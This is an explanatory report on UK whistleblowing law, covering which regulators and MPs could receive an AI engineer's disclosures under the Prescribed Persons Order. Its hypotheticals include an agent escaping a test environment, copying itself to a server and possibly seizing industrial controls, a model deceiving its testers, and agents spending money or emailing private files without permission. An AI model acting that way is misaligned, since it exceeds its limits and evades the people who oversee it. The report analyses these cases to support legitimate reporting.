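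How ministers draft the regulations will also affect whistleblowers. Section 216A lets ministers bring AI services within the definition of "regulated service". Workers could then report on those services to Ofcom without any change to the Order. Section 216A also lets ministers leave the definition alone and impose similar duties on AI companies separately, with similar powers for Ofcom. In that case, Ofcom could be regulating chatbots that its entry in the Order did not clearly cover, unless ministers amended the Order at the same time.

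### What the engineer could show Ofcom

The engineer first needs to work out what kind of service the chatbot is. The duties to protect children apply only if children are likely to use the service, so internal figures on users' ages could be important evidence if the company says its product is for adults.

| How the chatbot works | Main duty relevant to concern B | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
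| It searches the live web | Assess the risks to children and protect them from harmful search content | Logs of harmful answers that drew on search results |
| Users can share its output with each other | Assess the risks to children and protect them from harmful shared content | Moderation records and the company's risk assessment |
| It can generate pornography | Use highly effective age checks | Tests showing that children can get past the checks |
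| None of these | None under the Act at present | Evidence of the harm itself, for another recipient |

The Act mainly regulates a company's systems, so a single shocking conversation would probably matter less than proof that the company knew its safeguards were failing. Suppose the engineer has a report showing that the chatbot often gave self-harm advice to testers posing as 13-year-olds, and a month later the company completed a risk assessment that rated the risk as low and did not mention the tests. Together, the documents would suggest that the company had not assessed the risk properly, which breaches a legal obligation and is therefore a relevant failure.

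The engineer needs to be careful with the evidence. Conversations with children contain sensitive personal data, so the engineer needs to redact them. If the chatbot has produced images of child sexual abuse, copying or sending them could be a crime, and the engineer could lose whistleblower protection. The engineer should describe the images, tell Ofcom where the company stores them, and leave the files alone.

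People can also reasonably disagree about what the Act requires. In November 2026 Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the Act requires platforms to look for illegal content proactively, and that Ofcom's written evidence denied this. The witnesses had not had the opportunity to correct the transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). An engineer who took Collins's view in a report to Ofcom could reasonably believe that the company was breaking the law, even if a court later agreed with Ofcom.

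A mistake about a standalone chatbot is harder to defend. The engineer could cite Ofcom's own description of a grey area to show a reasonable belief that the matter was within Ofcom's remit. The company could reply that Ofcom has published the three conditions that put a chatbot outside the Act, and that the engineer knew the product met all of them because they had built it. A moderator who saw only the chatbot's answers could more easily show that the same mistake was reasonable.

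If the report concerns a standalone chatbot, the engineer may be legally safer making it to the NSPCC or the Children's Commissioner for England. The Commissioner's entry covers the rights, welfare and interests of children in England, and neither that entry nor the NSPCC's depends on whether a chatbot searches the web. But neither body regulates AI companies, so the engineer could be protected without the report reaching anyone who can order the company to change its product.

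### What Ofcom can demand and impose

If the service is regulated, Ofcom can order the company to hand over information, require a report from an outside expert, and interview staff. Ofcom could learn from an engineer's disclosure which test results to ask for. A company that gave false information in response would commit an offence.

Ofcom can require a company to correct a breach and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make other businesses withdraw their services from the company or block access to its product.

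Ofcom may not act quickly. Smith quotes written evidence in which Ofcom told the Lords committee that it has to consult on policies, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond to its decisions. These steps would apply even if the engineer had sent clear proof.

Some of the Act's architects think Ofcom's caution is part of the problem. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former Culture Secretary who helped design the regime, told the committee that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. The committee's chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child protection duties began. Wright did not see this as proof of failure, because online harms may be multiplying as regulation improves. Lorna Woods, an internet law professor whose work shaped the Act, noted that enforcement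 had only just begun. Both have an interest in defending the Act's design, but Woods's point about timing is a good reason not to judge Ofcom on early results.

### How many disclosures Ofcom receives

Prescribed persons such as Ofcom must report each year on how many disclosures they received within their remit, how many they decided to act on, and what they did. Ofcom has published yearly numbers since 2014-15, according to its *Annual whistleblowing report 2023-24*. That report lists online safety among Ofcom's subjects, but the 2023 order was in effect for only the last three months of the year it covers, and the illegal content duties were still a year away. Its totals also include disclosures about broadcasting, telecoms and post, so they are a poor guide to how many technology workers might approach Ofcom now. Ofcom's *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026)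 covers the year to March 2026, the first full year of the illegal content duties.

Even recent totals could leave out disclosures from AI workers. A prescribed person does not have to report disclosures that it reasonably believes are outside its description of matters. If five engineers made disclosures to Ofcom about standalone chatbots, Ofcom could omit all five, and ministers could not tell from the figures that anyone had needed a recipient.

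The engineer should not expect Ofcom to settle the particular case. Woodhouse explains that Ofcom uses complaints about online services to help judge whether a service is doing enough, but does not resolve them individually. A worker's disclosure could contribute to an investigation in a similar way, perhaps months later and alongside other evidence.

### Does concern D fall within the entry?

The escaped agent is almost certainly outside Ofcom's remit. The Online Safety Act places duties on companies that provide services to users, and an agent in a closed test environment has no outside users. The Act also exempts some tools that a business provides only for its own staff. If the agent escaped and posted threats on a social network, the network might have duties over those posts, but the AI company would not take on duties under the Act just by having built the agent.

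The regulations planned for 2027 are unlikely to change this. Section 216A defines an AI service as an internet service that can generate content. The *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which the Home Office and two other departments wrote for Parliament, explains the power in terms of UK users who might see illegal content or use a service to commit an offence. Regulations could therefore cover an agent on sale to the public that helps a customer commit fraud, but they would probably not cover an agent that breaks out of a test without anyone directing it.

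The withheld test results are more likely to be a matter for Ofcom if the company plans to put the model into a regulated service, because such a service must assess the risks before it makes a significant change. In October 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it. If the engineer's company were about to put its new model into a chatbot that searches the web, and left out of its risk assessment test results showing that the model readily helps people commit terrorism offences, the engineer could report a likely breach to Ofcom before the launch. The breach would be the poor assessment, however, and the company would still have no duty under the Act to tell AISI about the results. If it kept the model for internal use, it would not have to make the assessment, whatever the tests showed.

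Parliament can regulate a tool before anyone offers it to the public. The Crime and Policing Act creates offences of making or possessing image generators designed to produce child sexual abuse images, and they apply to companies as well as individuals, as Osborne Clarke explains. But these criminal offences target tools made or adapted for that purpose, and give Ofcom no general role in checking what AI companies build. An engineer who reported the agent's escape to Ofcom would struggle to show a reasonable belief that the matter was within its remit, since Ofcom has said publicly that it can act only on harms the Online Safety Act covers.

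## The Competition and Markets Authority and misleading claims

Concern C, that the company makes false claims to customers about the safety of its product, is a matter for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) if those customers are consumers. The CMA enforces both consumer protection law and competition law, and *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* gives it a separate description of matters for each:

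- For consumer protection, the CMA can receive "Matters concerning the sale of goods or the supply of services" that "adversely affect the interests of consumers".
- For competition, it can receive reports about "Competition affecting markets in the United Kingdom", with express mention of the digital markets rules in Part 1 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

Parliament added the words about Part 1, which regulates the most powerful digital companies, from 1 January 2025. The same Act rewrote much of consumer law and gave the CMA new powers to enforce it, but the consumer description needed no change because it names a subject rather than a statute. The government's public list, *Whistleblowing*, still omitted the words about Part 1 in November 2025. This should do little harm, since most reports about those companies' market power would concern competition anyway.

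### Enforcing consumer law without a court

Before April 2025 the CMA had to ask a court to decide whether a company had broken consumer law. It can now decide for itself, as GRC Report's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft Over Copilot Subscription Changes* explains. The CMA first gathers evidence, which it can order the company to hand over. If it provisionally finds a breach, it sends the company a notice and considers the reply before making a final decision. That decision can require the company to change its conduct, compensate consumers and pay a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The company can appeal to a court.

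Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under these powers by October 2026. Since April it had settled seven cases, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered over £2.3 million in redress. Most of the cases concern prices or reviews. One involves an AI product, but it is about subscriptions rather than safety. The CMA's *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* (2026) concerns whether Microsoft gave customers clear information about their options when it added features such as its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 plans.

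The CMA has also told AI companies what it expects of them. On 9 March 2026 it published a report on AI agents and consumers, along with guidance for businesses, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). The CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), states that a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. It also tells businesses not to overstate what AI can do.

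In November 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. The CMA (2026) said that Meta had made its terms fairer after several weeks of discussions. The CMA also said it would closely review how Muse worked in practice.

An earlier CMA review, begun in 2023, covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. One of the principles it produced is that consumers and businesses should have the right information about a model's risks and limitations. The principles are not law, so an engineer who reported only a breach of them would not show a relevant failure.

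### When a safety claim is unfair

The 2024 Act bans unfair commercial practices towards consumers. A false statement about a product is normally unfair if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as buying the product or keeping a subscription. The CMA does not have to show that anyone complained or that the company meant to mislead.

Some practices, such as falsely claiming that a public body has approved a product, are unfair whatever their effect on consumers' decisions. The table shows how these rules apply to four claims the engineer's company might make.

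| Claim to consumers | What the engineer knows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always asks before spending your money | In tests, it often paid without asking | Unfair, because the claim is false and would influence people who sign up |
| The AI Security Institute has approved this model | The Institute tested the model but did not approve it | Unfair, with no need to show an effect on consumers |
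| This is our most thoroughly tested model | Managers cut the testing short | Depends on how much testing earlier models had |
| We are committed to safe AI | Colleagues think the company is rushing | Probably not unfair, because the claim is too vague to prove false |

A company can also mislead by leaving out information that consumers need. The CMA said in its statement on Muse that suppliers should make people aware of an agent's risks and limitations when they sign up. If the engineer's company knew that its agent sometimes emailed private files to strangers and did not mention this, the omission could be unfair even if every sentence in its advertising was true.

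Breaking a firm commitment in a code of conduct can also be misleading if the company has said the code binds it. This might apply to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. But a company could argue that it made those commitments to governments, and that few consumers had heard of them when they chose a chatbot.

### Claims made only to businesses

Many AI companies sell mainly to other businesses, but the ban on unfair commercial practices only protects people acting wholly or mainly outside their work. Suppose the company tells a law firm that its agent never sends documents outside the firm, and the engineer has logs showing that it does. Separate regulations from 2008 forbid advertising that misleads business customers, so the engineer may still be able to show a breach of a legal obligation. It is less clear that the CMA is the right recipient, because its consumer description requires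 an adverse effect on consumers.

The engineer could reply that the harm reaches consumers through the law firm's private clients. The same argument would work if the customer were a business using the model to build an app for the public. The CMA's *How best to make a competition or consumer law complaint* also invites complaints about practices that harm "consumers or fair-dealing businesses". An engineer who had read that page could more easily show that they reasonably believed the matter was within the CMA's remit.

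If no consumer is affected even indirectly, the Business Secretary may be a safer choice. The Business Secretary's entry in the Order covers "fraud, and other misconduct, in relation to companies". It also covers "consumer safety", although the government's public list omits this. Local trading standards services are also on the list, but only for compliance with consumer protection legislation, so they are an alternative only for claims made to the public, not those made to the law firm.

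### What the engineer's evidence adds

Anyone can read an advertisement, but test results usually stay inside the company. The CMA made a similar point about Muse, saying that suppliers of AI agents will always know far more than their customers about how the product works and its risks. The engineer can therefore supply proof that the claim was false, which a customer's complaint would lack.

The most useful evidence would be a dated copy of the claim and a dated test report that contradicts it. The report must cover the version of the model that the company sold. A failed test in March does not make a claim in June false if the company fixed the problem in May. The CMA need not prove intent, but emails showing that the marketing team had seen the report could persuade it to treat the breach as more serious.

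The CMA tells potential whistleblowers that they do not have to know everything or be certain that the behaviour is illegal. This is correct, but section 43F still requires them to reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. An engineer who had heard about the failed tests only from a colleague could do everything the CMA asks and still lose in a tribunal, as Barton did after his email to the ICO.

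Few workers report to the CMA. *Whistleblowing statistics* (2025) records 32 disclosures in the year to March 2025. The CMA investigated 16 of them further and held the other 16 for intelligence only. The ICO received about eight times as many disclosures the year before, but took further action on a much smaller share. The CMA's figures do not show how many disclosures concerned AI, and they cover a year that ended just before the CMA gained the power to decide consumer cases itself. *Whistleblowing: disclosures in 2025 to 2026* gives the CMA's total for the year to March 2026.

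### Concern D as a consumer matter

An agent's escape from a test environment could be evidence of a breach of consumer law if the company sells the agent, or a product built on the same model, and tells customers that it stays within the limits they set. The escape is not itself a breach, so the engineer would report the company's claim as false and cite the escape as evidence.

The engineer may also have a case even if the company made no false claim. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content that consumers pay for to be of satisfactory quality, which includes safety. If the escaped agent interfered with customers' accounts, the engineer could reasonably say that the service harmed consumers. If the company had built the model only for its own researchers, there would be no consumer to mislead or harm.

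The same limit applies to the test results that the company withheld from AISI. If the company advertised that it gave AISI all its results, the statement would be false, and some consumers might have relied on it. If it said nothing, the engineer would have to argue that consumers needed the results to make an informed choice. That argument is plausible if the results show that the model tends to leak users' passwords. It is much harder to make if they show that the model can help someone produce a pathogen, because that danger falls on the public at large and the product would still work well for the buyer.

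A report to the CMA also might not reach AISI, because Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 restricts what the CMA can disclose about a business. The CMA could consult AISI to help with its own investigation, but it could not pass on the results merely because AISI would find them useful.

### Competition and the largest technology companies

The digital markets part of the CMA's entry concerns companies with "strategic market status". The CMA gives a company this status for a digital activity in which it has substantial and entrenched market power, and can then set rules for how the company behaves. The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports three designations, for Google's search business and the mobile ecosystems of Google and Apple.

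Google's designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer search queries with generated text. It does not cover the Gemini assistant, though the CMA is keeping that decision under review. Since 3 June 2026, the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) has required Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI. An engineer at Google who found that an AI feature still used a publisher's articles after it had opted out could report this to the CMA, and the added words would remove any doubt that the matter was within the CMA's remit.

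More companies may come under these rules. In May 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft has strategic market status in business software (CMA, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, 2026). Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* notes that the investigation covers Copilot features for business and public sector users. In October the CMA opened a competition investigation into Meta's terms for publishers' content, including its use for AI (Stanciuc, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI*, 2026). All of this work concerns market power, and a dominant company does not break competition law by testing its models badly.

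### Rewards for reporting cartels

The CMA pays some informants only for information about cartels, in which businesses secretly agree not to compete. The CMA's *Rewards for information about cartels* (2014) offers up to £250,000. The amount depends on what the information achieves, how much harm it helps to stop, and the effort and risk involved. The CMA can refuse to pay without giving reasons. It pays rewards only at the end of the investigation but reimburses expenses along the way. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business and Trade*, the CMA has paid rewards but does not publish figures, because even totals could help a company work out that someone had informed on it.

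The reward scheme is separate from whistleblower protection. An informant does not have to be a worker, and receiving a reward does not prove that a disclosure was protected. Asking for a reward does not rule out protection either, because section 43F has no condition about personal gain, but the engineer would still need to reasonably believe that the disclosure was in the public interest. There is no reward for reporting concern C, however large the fraud on consumers.

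People who took part in a cartel can seek immunity through the CMA's leniency programme, but normally get no reward. The rewards guidance allows exceptions, such as an employee whose managers occasionally sent them to a cartel meeting. But the CMA's *Working with us to tackle cartels* (2019) rules out a reward for anyone who participated. An engineer who had attended a cartel meeting should take legal advice before contacting the CMA.

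### Agreements to slow AI development

Suppose the engineer learns that the company has agreed with two rivals to delay their next models for six months, because all three think the models are unsafe. The CMA's definition of a cartel includes agreements "to limit or prevent the supply or production of a product", and the Competition Act 1998 mentions agreements that limit technical development. The engineer could therefore reasonably believe that the agreement was unlawful if the companies meant it to take effect in the UK. The competition half of the CMA's entry would plainly cover the report. A company that paused by itself would not break this law, because there would be no agreement.

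The agreement might still be lawful. The 1998 Act exempts agreements that bring benefits such as technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of those benefits, the restrictions are no wider than necessary and substantial competition remains. A short delay while the companies fixed a shared security flaw might qualify. An indefinite pause by all the leading developers would be less likely to, particularly since its main benefit might be to the public and not to the people who buy AI products. For agreements to tackle climate change, the CMA's 2023 guidance allows companies to count benefits to all UK consumers, and AI companies could ask for similar treatment.

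Sharing safety research is less likely to be a problem. Companies can usually exchange methods for detecting dangerous behaviour without reducing competition, but also discussing prices or launch dates would be riskier. The criminal cartel offence, which carries up to five years in prison, generally does not apply to arrangements that companies have properly published in advance, though publication would not protect them from civil fines.

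The engineer would not have to resolve these questions before reporting. Under section 43F, a worker who reasonably but wrongly thought that a safety agreement was an illegal cartel could still be protected, and might also ask for a reward. But an engineer who wanted to report that one company was about to release the same unsafe model would have no equally clear recipient.

Competition law could also help a worker concerned that companies are doing too little about safety. In 2025 the CMA fined several carmakers that had, among other things, agreed not to advertise how far their cars exceeded the legal minimum for recyclability. If AI companies agreed not to compete on safety, or jointly decided to withhold test results from AISI, the engineer could report the agreement to the CMA as a restriction of competition. Concern D as it stands involves only one company, so the engineer could not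 report it on this basis.

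## The Health and Safety Executive and members of Parliament

Data protection, online safety and consumer law each cover only part of concern D (the escaped agent and the withheld test results). A few entries in the Order are worded broadly enough that the engineer might rely on them for more of it. The main ones are for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, and members of Parliament. Ministers changed some remits from 2 June 2026, according to the update history of *Whistleblowing*, the government's public list, so a worker should check the current wording before relying on it.

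As of April 2026, *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* lists HSE for matters about "the health and safety of the public" that arise "out of or in connection with the activities of persons at work". This applies only to industries and work activities for which HSE enforces health and safety law. The wording does not mention factories, machinery or any particular technology. Building and testing an AI model is work, so any danger the model poses to the public seems at first sight to be covered.

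### The argument from section 3

The phrase about the activities of persons at work also appears in section 1 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which makes protecting the public one of the Act's purposes. Section 3 places a corresponding duty on employers, and breaching it is a crime. They must run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks.

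The engineer could use section 3 to build the following argument:

1. Training and testing models is part of the company's business, so the duty applies to how the company does it.
2. The duty is about risk, so nobody has to have been hurt. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over legionella bacteria in a museum's cooling system, although the prosecution had not shown that any passer-by breathed them in.
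3. An escaped agent is comparable. Something dangerous got out of the place where the company was supposed to contain it, and people outside were at risk from then on.
4. The company could reasonably have done more, for example by disconnecting the test machines from the internet. If HSE prosecuted, the company would have to prove that it could not.

This argument also avoids the difficulty of applying the word "likely" in section 43B of the 1996 Act to improbable harms. Exposing the public to a real risk without reasonable precautions already breaches section 3, and a breach of a legal obligation is itself a relevant failure. The engineer could therefore report a small chance of a disaster without claiming that it is likely.

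In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords said that the 1974 Act is concerned with material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones. If the agent had copied itself to a rented server and done nothing there, the company would call the risk fanciful. The engineer would then need evidence of what the agent could have done next, such as earlier tests in which it had taken over industrial controls.

Section 3 is less useful for the withheld results, because it does not require the company to send anything to AISI. However, regulations from 1999 require employers to assess the risks their business poses to the public. If the tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the company released it with a risk assessment that ignored those results, the engineer could report the assessment as a breach. The company would reply that any danger came from customers who chose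 to commit a crime, which is a better answer than it would have for an agent that escaped without anyone's help.

### Who inspects an AI company's office

HSE's entry applies only where HSE is the enforcing authority, and for many AI companies it probably is not. The Health and Safety (Enforcing Authority) Regulations 1998 divide workplaces between HSE and local authorities, mostly by the main activity at the site. HSE covers workplaces such as factories, farms and laboratories, while local authorities cover most shops, restaurants and offices. The regulations treat producing computer software as an office activity, so a company that trains and tests models from a London office block is likely to come under the borough council. One that also has a robotics workshop or a biology laboratory might come under HSE if the work done there were the main activity at the site.

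Local authorities that enforce health and safety law have their own entry in the Order, which covers danger to the public in almost the same words as HSE's. On a strict reading, the right prescribed person for a disclosure about an escaped AI agent may therefore be the local council.

The council's inspectors, like HSE's, can enter premises and require people to answer questions. They can also issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that involves a risk of serious personal injury. But a council is unlikely to employ anyone who could read the agent's logs and judge whether there was such a risk.

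An engineer might understandably report to HSE by mistake. Under the Order, HSE can receive reports about danger to the public only from activities for which it is the enforcing authority. The November 2025 version of *Whistleblowing* lists HSE's industries and the safety of workers and the public as separate bullet points, so a reader could reasonably conclude that HSE takes reports about any danger to the public from work. The engineer could avoid the problem by sending the same report to both bodies.

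### What HSE says about AI

HSE set out its approach to regulating AI in January 2026. It does not treat AI as a separate or exceptional category of risk, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

Parts of HSE's statement would help the engineer. HSE explains that the 1974 Act sets goals without prescribing how to meet them, so it applies whatever technology an employer uses. HSE also expects employers to deal with cyber security threats when controlling the risks of AI, and says its own role includes cases "where AI impacts on HSE's role to protect people and places".

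The rest of the statement is narrower. HSE says it regulates AI that affects health and safety in workplaces where it is the enforcing authority, and AI used in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and other products for use at work. This plainly covers a warehouse robot that injures a packer, but it is much less clear whether it covers a developer whose unreleased model escapes its test environment.

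HSE's experience is also mostly industrial. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE study of about 250 cases of AI in the industries HSE regulates. The cases fell into four areas: maintenance, safety management, control of equipment and plant, and monitoring of workers and workplaces. In 2026/27, HSE plans to evaluate pesticide sprayers that use AI to find their targets, and to research how relying on AI affects people's performance in hazardous industries. AISI has supported HSE research on AI at sites where a major accident could happen. None of this is experience of testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

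HSE's role in public safety has also shrunk. HSE's *Building Safety* (2026) announced in February 2026 that the Building Safety Regulator had left HSE to become a separate body.

HSE intends to consult on changes to the 2013 regulations that require employers to report certain injuries and dangerous incidents, which could eventually matter for concern D. A laboratory must already report the accidental release of a biological agent likely to cause severe illness, but there is no equivalent duty to report the escape of an AI agent. If ministers added one, a company that hid an escape would breach a specific legal duty. HSE has mentioned digital reporting as a subject for the consultation, but not AI incidents.

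### What a tribunal might accept

Section 43F requires the engineer only to reasonably believe that HSE's entry covers concern D, not to prove it. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), the Employment Appeal Tribunal said that what is reasonable depends on what the worker knows, so a tribunal can expect more of a surgeon judging an operation than of a layperson. By the same reasoning, a tribunal could expect an AI engineer to describe the agent's behaviour accurately, but should be more forgiving of a mistake about which authority enforces safety law in an office.

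The result would depend heavily on the facts:

- If the agent interfered with a hospital's computers or a factory's controls, the engineer would have a strong case.
- If it copied itself to a server and caused no harm, the case would be arguable, provided that the engineer had evidence of a material risk.
- Results showing that a model on sale could help someone make a pathogen would also be arguable, but harder to connect to HSE's work.

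If HSE had already replied that the matter was outside its remit, the engineer would find a second report to HSE difficult to defend and would do better to try the council.

The Order's health and safety entries therefore probably protect a frontier AI worker who reports a physical danger with good evidence. They offer much less protection to a worker who has only early warning signs, which is when a report to AISI might be most useful.

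### Telling an MP

The entry for MPs covers "Any matter specified in this column", which means anything the Order lists for another prescribed person. Members of the Scottish Parliament have had an identical entry since 15 December 2022, when *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2022* came into force. As of April 2026, peers and members of the Welsh Parliament had no such entry.

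The government's public list includes "your MP or your MSP" among the people workers can blow the whistle to, but omits the condition that the matter must be listed in the column. The phrase "your MP" is also too narrow, because the Order does not require the MP to be the worker's own. The engineer could write to any MP, including one who chairs a committee with an interest in AI.

Telling an MP does not fill the gap for frontier AI, because the matter must be in the column. Suppose the company had signed a binding contract to give AISI its test results, then withheld those showing that the model deceives its testers. This would be a relevant failure, but no entry covers contracts with AISI or the testing of AI models. If the results showed no danger to anyone's health and the engineer could not reasonably connect them to another entry, section 43F would not protect a report to either an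 MP or HSE.

The report would then be a wider disclosure. An MP would probably be a more reasonable recipient than a newspaper, but the engineer would have to meet all the other conditions of section 43G or 43H.

Telling an MP is more useful when the matter is on the list but the worker cannot tell which body is responsible for it. An engineer who is unsure whether HSE or the council enforces safety law at the office can tell an MP without finding out, because danger to the public from work is a listed matter whichever body enforces the law. The engineer could also include concerns A, B and C in the same letter.

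MPs cannot inspect a company or order it to hand over its logs. They can question ministers and raise the matter in the Commons, where nobody can sue them for what they say. According to the government's 2026 guidance, *Whistleblowing*, MPs are also exempt from publishing the annual reports required of most prescribed persons. Ministers therefore cannot use those reports to find out how many AI workers have gone to MPs for lack of a more suitable recipient.

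However, the wording means that if ministers added the safety of frontier AI to the Order for any one body, every MP and MSP could receive disclosures about it from the same day.

### The "cyber" heading

In November 2025, the "Cyber" heading on the government's public list contained only the energy regulator Ofgem and the Energy Secretary, though the heading might seem to cover an agent that breaks into another company's systems. The government added the heading in March 2023 and removed HSE from it that July as a mistaken duplicate.

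The Energy Secretary's entry covers functions under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services to secure their networks and report serious incidents. Ofgem's entry covers gas, electricity and its other functions, including those under the same regulations. Neither entry covers hacking in general. HSE remains on the Order for the work it does under the regulations on the Energy Secretary's behalf.

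Whether the engineer could report an intrusion to one of these bodies would depend on whose systems the agent entered:

- For an electricity or gas network, Ofgem or the Energy Secretary would be a plausible recipient.
- For a water supplier in England or Wales, it would be the Chief Inspector of Drinking Water, whose entry expressly includes network security.
- For a software company that supplied no essential service, no entry would cover the intrusion as such, although the Information Commission could receive a report if the agent had taken personal data.

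Even an attack on a power network would fall only partly within the regulator's remit, because the 2018 regulations place duties on the network's operator, not on the company whose agent attacked it. Workers can report failures by organisations other than their employer, so the engineer could report that the operator had weak defences or had concealed the incident. The AI company's failure to contain its agent would be relevant but outside the regulator's remit.

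The National Crime Agency leads the UK's response to serious cybercrime, but its entry on the list covers bribery and compliance with laws on terrorism, the proceeds of crime and money laundering, and does not mention computer misuse. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, is not on the list. An engineer who told either body about a break-in would normally be making a wider disclosure, although these are the public bodies most likely to understand it.

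### Secretaries of state

Besides the Energy Secretary, the Order names the secretaries of state for business, education, health and transport, but it lists none of them for AI. The Education Secretary's entry covers schools and colleges, and the Transport Secretary's includes shipping, vehicle standards and transport security.

The Health Secretary is the best candidate to receive some of the withheld results. The Health Secretary's entry covers matters relating to "protecting the public in England from disease or other dangers to health" under the National Health Service Act 2006. Evidence that a model could help a novice make a pathogen fits this entry better than any other. The engineer could send it directly to the UK Health Security Agency, which carries out some of the Health Secretary's public health work and has staff who understand infectious disease. But the Health Secretary does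 not regulate AI companies, and the argument would not work for results about hacking or deception.

The Business Secretary's consumer safety remit might cover a dangerous AI product on sale to the public, but not a model the company keeps for itself. The engineer could also argue that hiding test results is company misconduct, which the same entry covers, but under the public list these reports go to the Insolvency Service, which mainly deals with abuse of the company system. A tribunal might well read the entry as having the same focus.

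### Regulators of particular sectors

Other regulators on the list can receive concerns about AI used in the sectors they oversee. Workers can also report directly to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) under the Health Secretary's entry, although the MHRA is not itself a prescribed person. The table gives an example for each of three sectors.

| Sector | Recipient | What the entry covers | AI concern it could receive | AI concern outside its sector |
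|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and devices | MHRA, for the Health Secretary | Public health functions, including regulation of medicines and medical devices | A manufacturer hid that its diagnostic software misses tumours | The same underlying model writes harmful computer code |
| Nuclear | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Danger to workers or the public from work on nuclear sites and certain defence sites | An AI tool gives a reactor's operators unsafe advice | An agent escapes from a test in a London office |
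| Aviation | Civil Aviation Authority | Compliance with civil aviation law, including safety and security | An airline's AI system passes faulty parts as safe | A developer withholds a general-purpose model's test results from AISI |

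## What financial regulators do with whistleblowers' reports

Financial regulators are also on the list, so an engineer at a bank could tell them about an AI system that was mis-selling loans. They receive hundreds of reports a year and publish figures on the outcomes, which makes them the clearest example of what a prescribed person does with a report.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of nearly 35,000 businesses. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of about 1,300 banks, insurers and other firms. Each has its own description of matters in the Order, and the Bank has a separate one covering payment systems, clearing houses and banknotes.

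### From first contact to closure

The FCA describes its process on a web page, *Whistleblowing*:

1. A worker phones, emails, writes or fills in an online form. A dedicated whistleblowing team takes the report and asks questions.
2. The team decides whether to treat the report as whistleblowing. In a freedom of information response, the FCA explained that the team asks whether the person is a current or former worker at a regulated firm, or someone else who needs confidentiality, such as a relative. It also asks whether the matter is relevant to the FCA's work.
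3. The team writes up the information without the person's name and stores it on a searchable system. The whistleblower gets a reference number and a point of contact.
4. FCA staff who know the firm, or the kind of conduct, compare the anonymised report with what they already have. They decide whether to investigate or act.
5. Those staff tell the whistleblowing team what they decided.
6. The team writes to the whistleblower and closes the case.

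Investigators therefore work from a report that does not name the whistleblower, so they are less likely to reveal the name accidentally while talking to the firm. Any questions they have for the whistleblower must go through the whistleblowing team, which knows the name but does not investigate. That may work well for a mis-sold pension, but a team that did not understand an AI agent's logs could easily garble a question about them.

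The FCA accepts anonymous reports but warns that it may make less progress if it cannot ask for clarification. According to the National Audit Office, which examined the FCA's procedures in 2015, the FCA does not confirm to a firm that a whistleblower exists unless the whistleblower agrees.

Whistleblowers learn little while a case is open. Protect reported that the FCA once offered updates every three months, but the FCA now says it cannot give regular substantive updates. Even the closing letter may be vague, because section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts what the FCA can reveal about firms. Macfarlanes' *FCA plans response to dissatisfaction of whistleblowers* suggests that policymakers may need to address the conflict between this rule and whistleblowers' wish to know what happened.

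### How many reports lead to action

The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) records 1,375 new reports in the year to March 2026, 22% more than the year before. The FCA closed 1,252 cases in the same period, some of which had arrived in earlier years.

| Outcome of closed cases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement or restricting what a firm may do | 59 | 5% |
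| Action to reduce harm, such as visiting a firm or asking it for information | 464 | 37% |
| Informed the FCA's work, with no direct action on the report | 662 | 53% |
| Kept for reference, with no sign of harm | 43 | 3% |
| Other, including duplicates and matters outside the FCA's remit | 24 | 2% |

The FCA adds the first two rows together and reports that 42% of closed cases led to direct action. In most of those cases the action was the milder kind, which can be as little as a request for information. The other 58% closed without direct action, although a report that only informs the FCA's work may still matter later if the FCA receives others about the same firm.

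The PRA and the Bank received far fewer. The Bank of England's *Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2026) lists 271 disclosures in the same year, 257 of which they considered protected. Of those 257, 17 helped supervisors manage a potential risk, 94 provided information to keep for future reference, 57 were of low value and 89 were still under assessment. The Bank also passed the 14 unprotected disclosures to its supervisors, since information can be useful even if the person who sent it has no legal protection.

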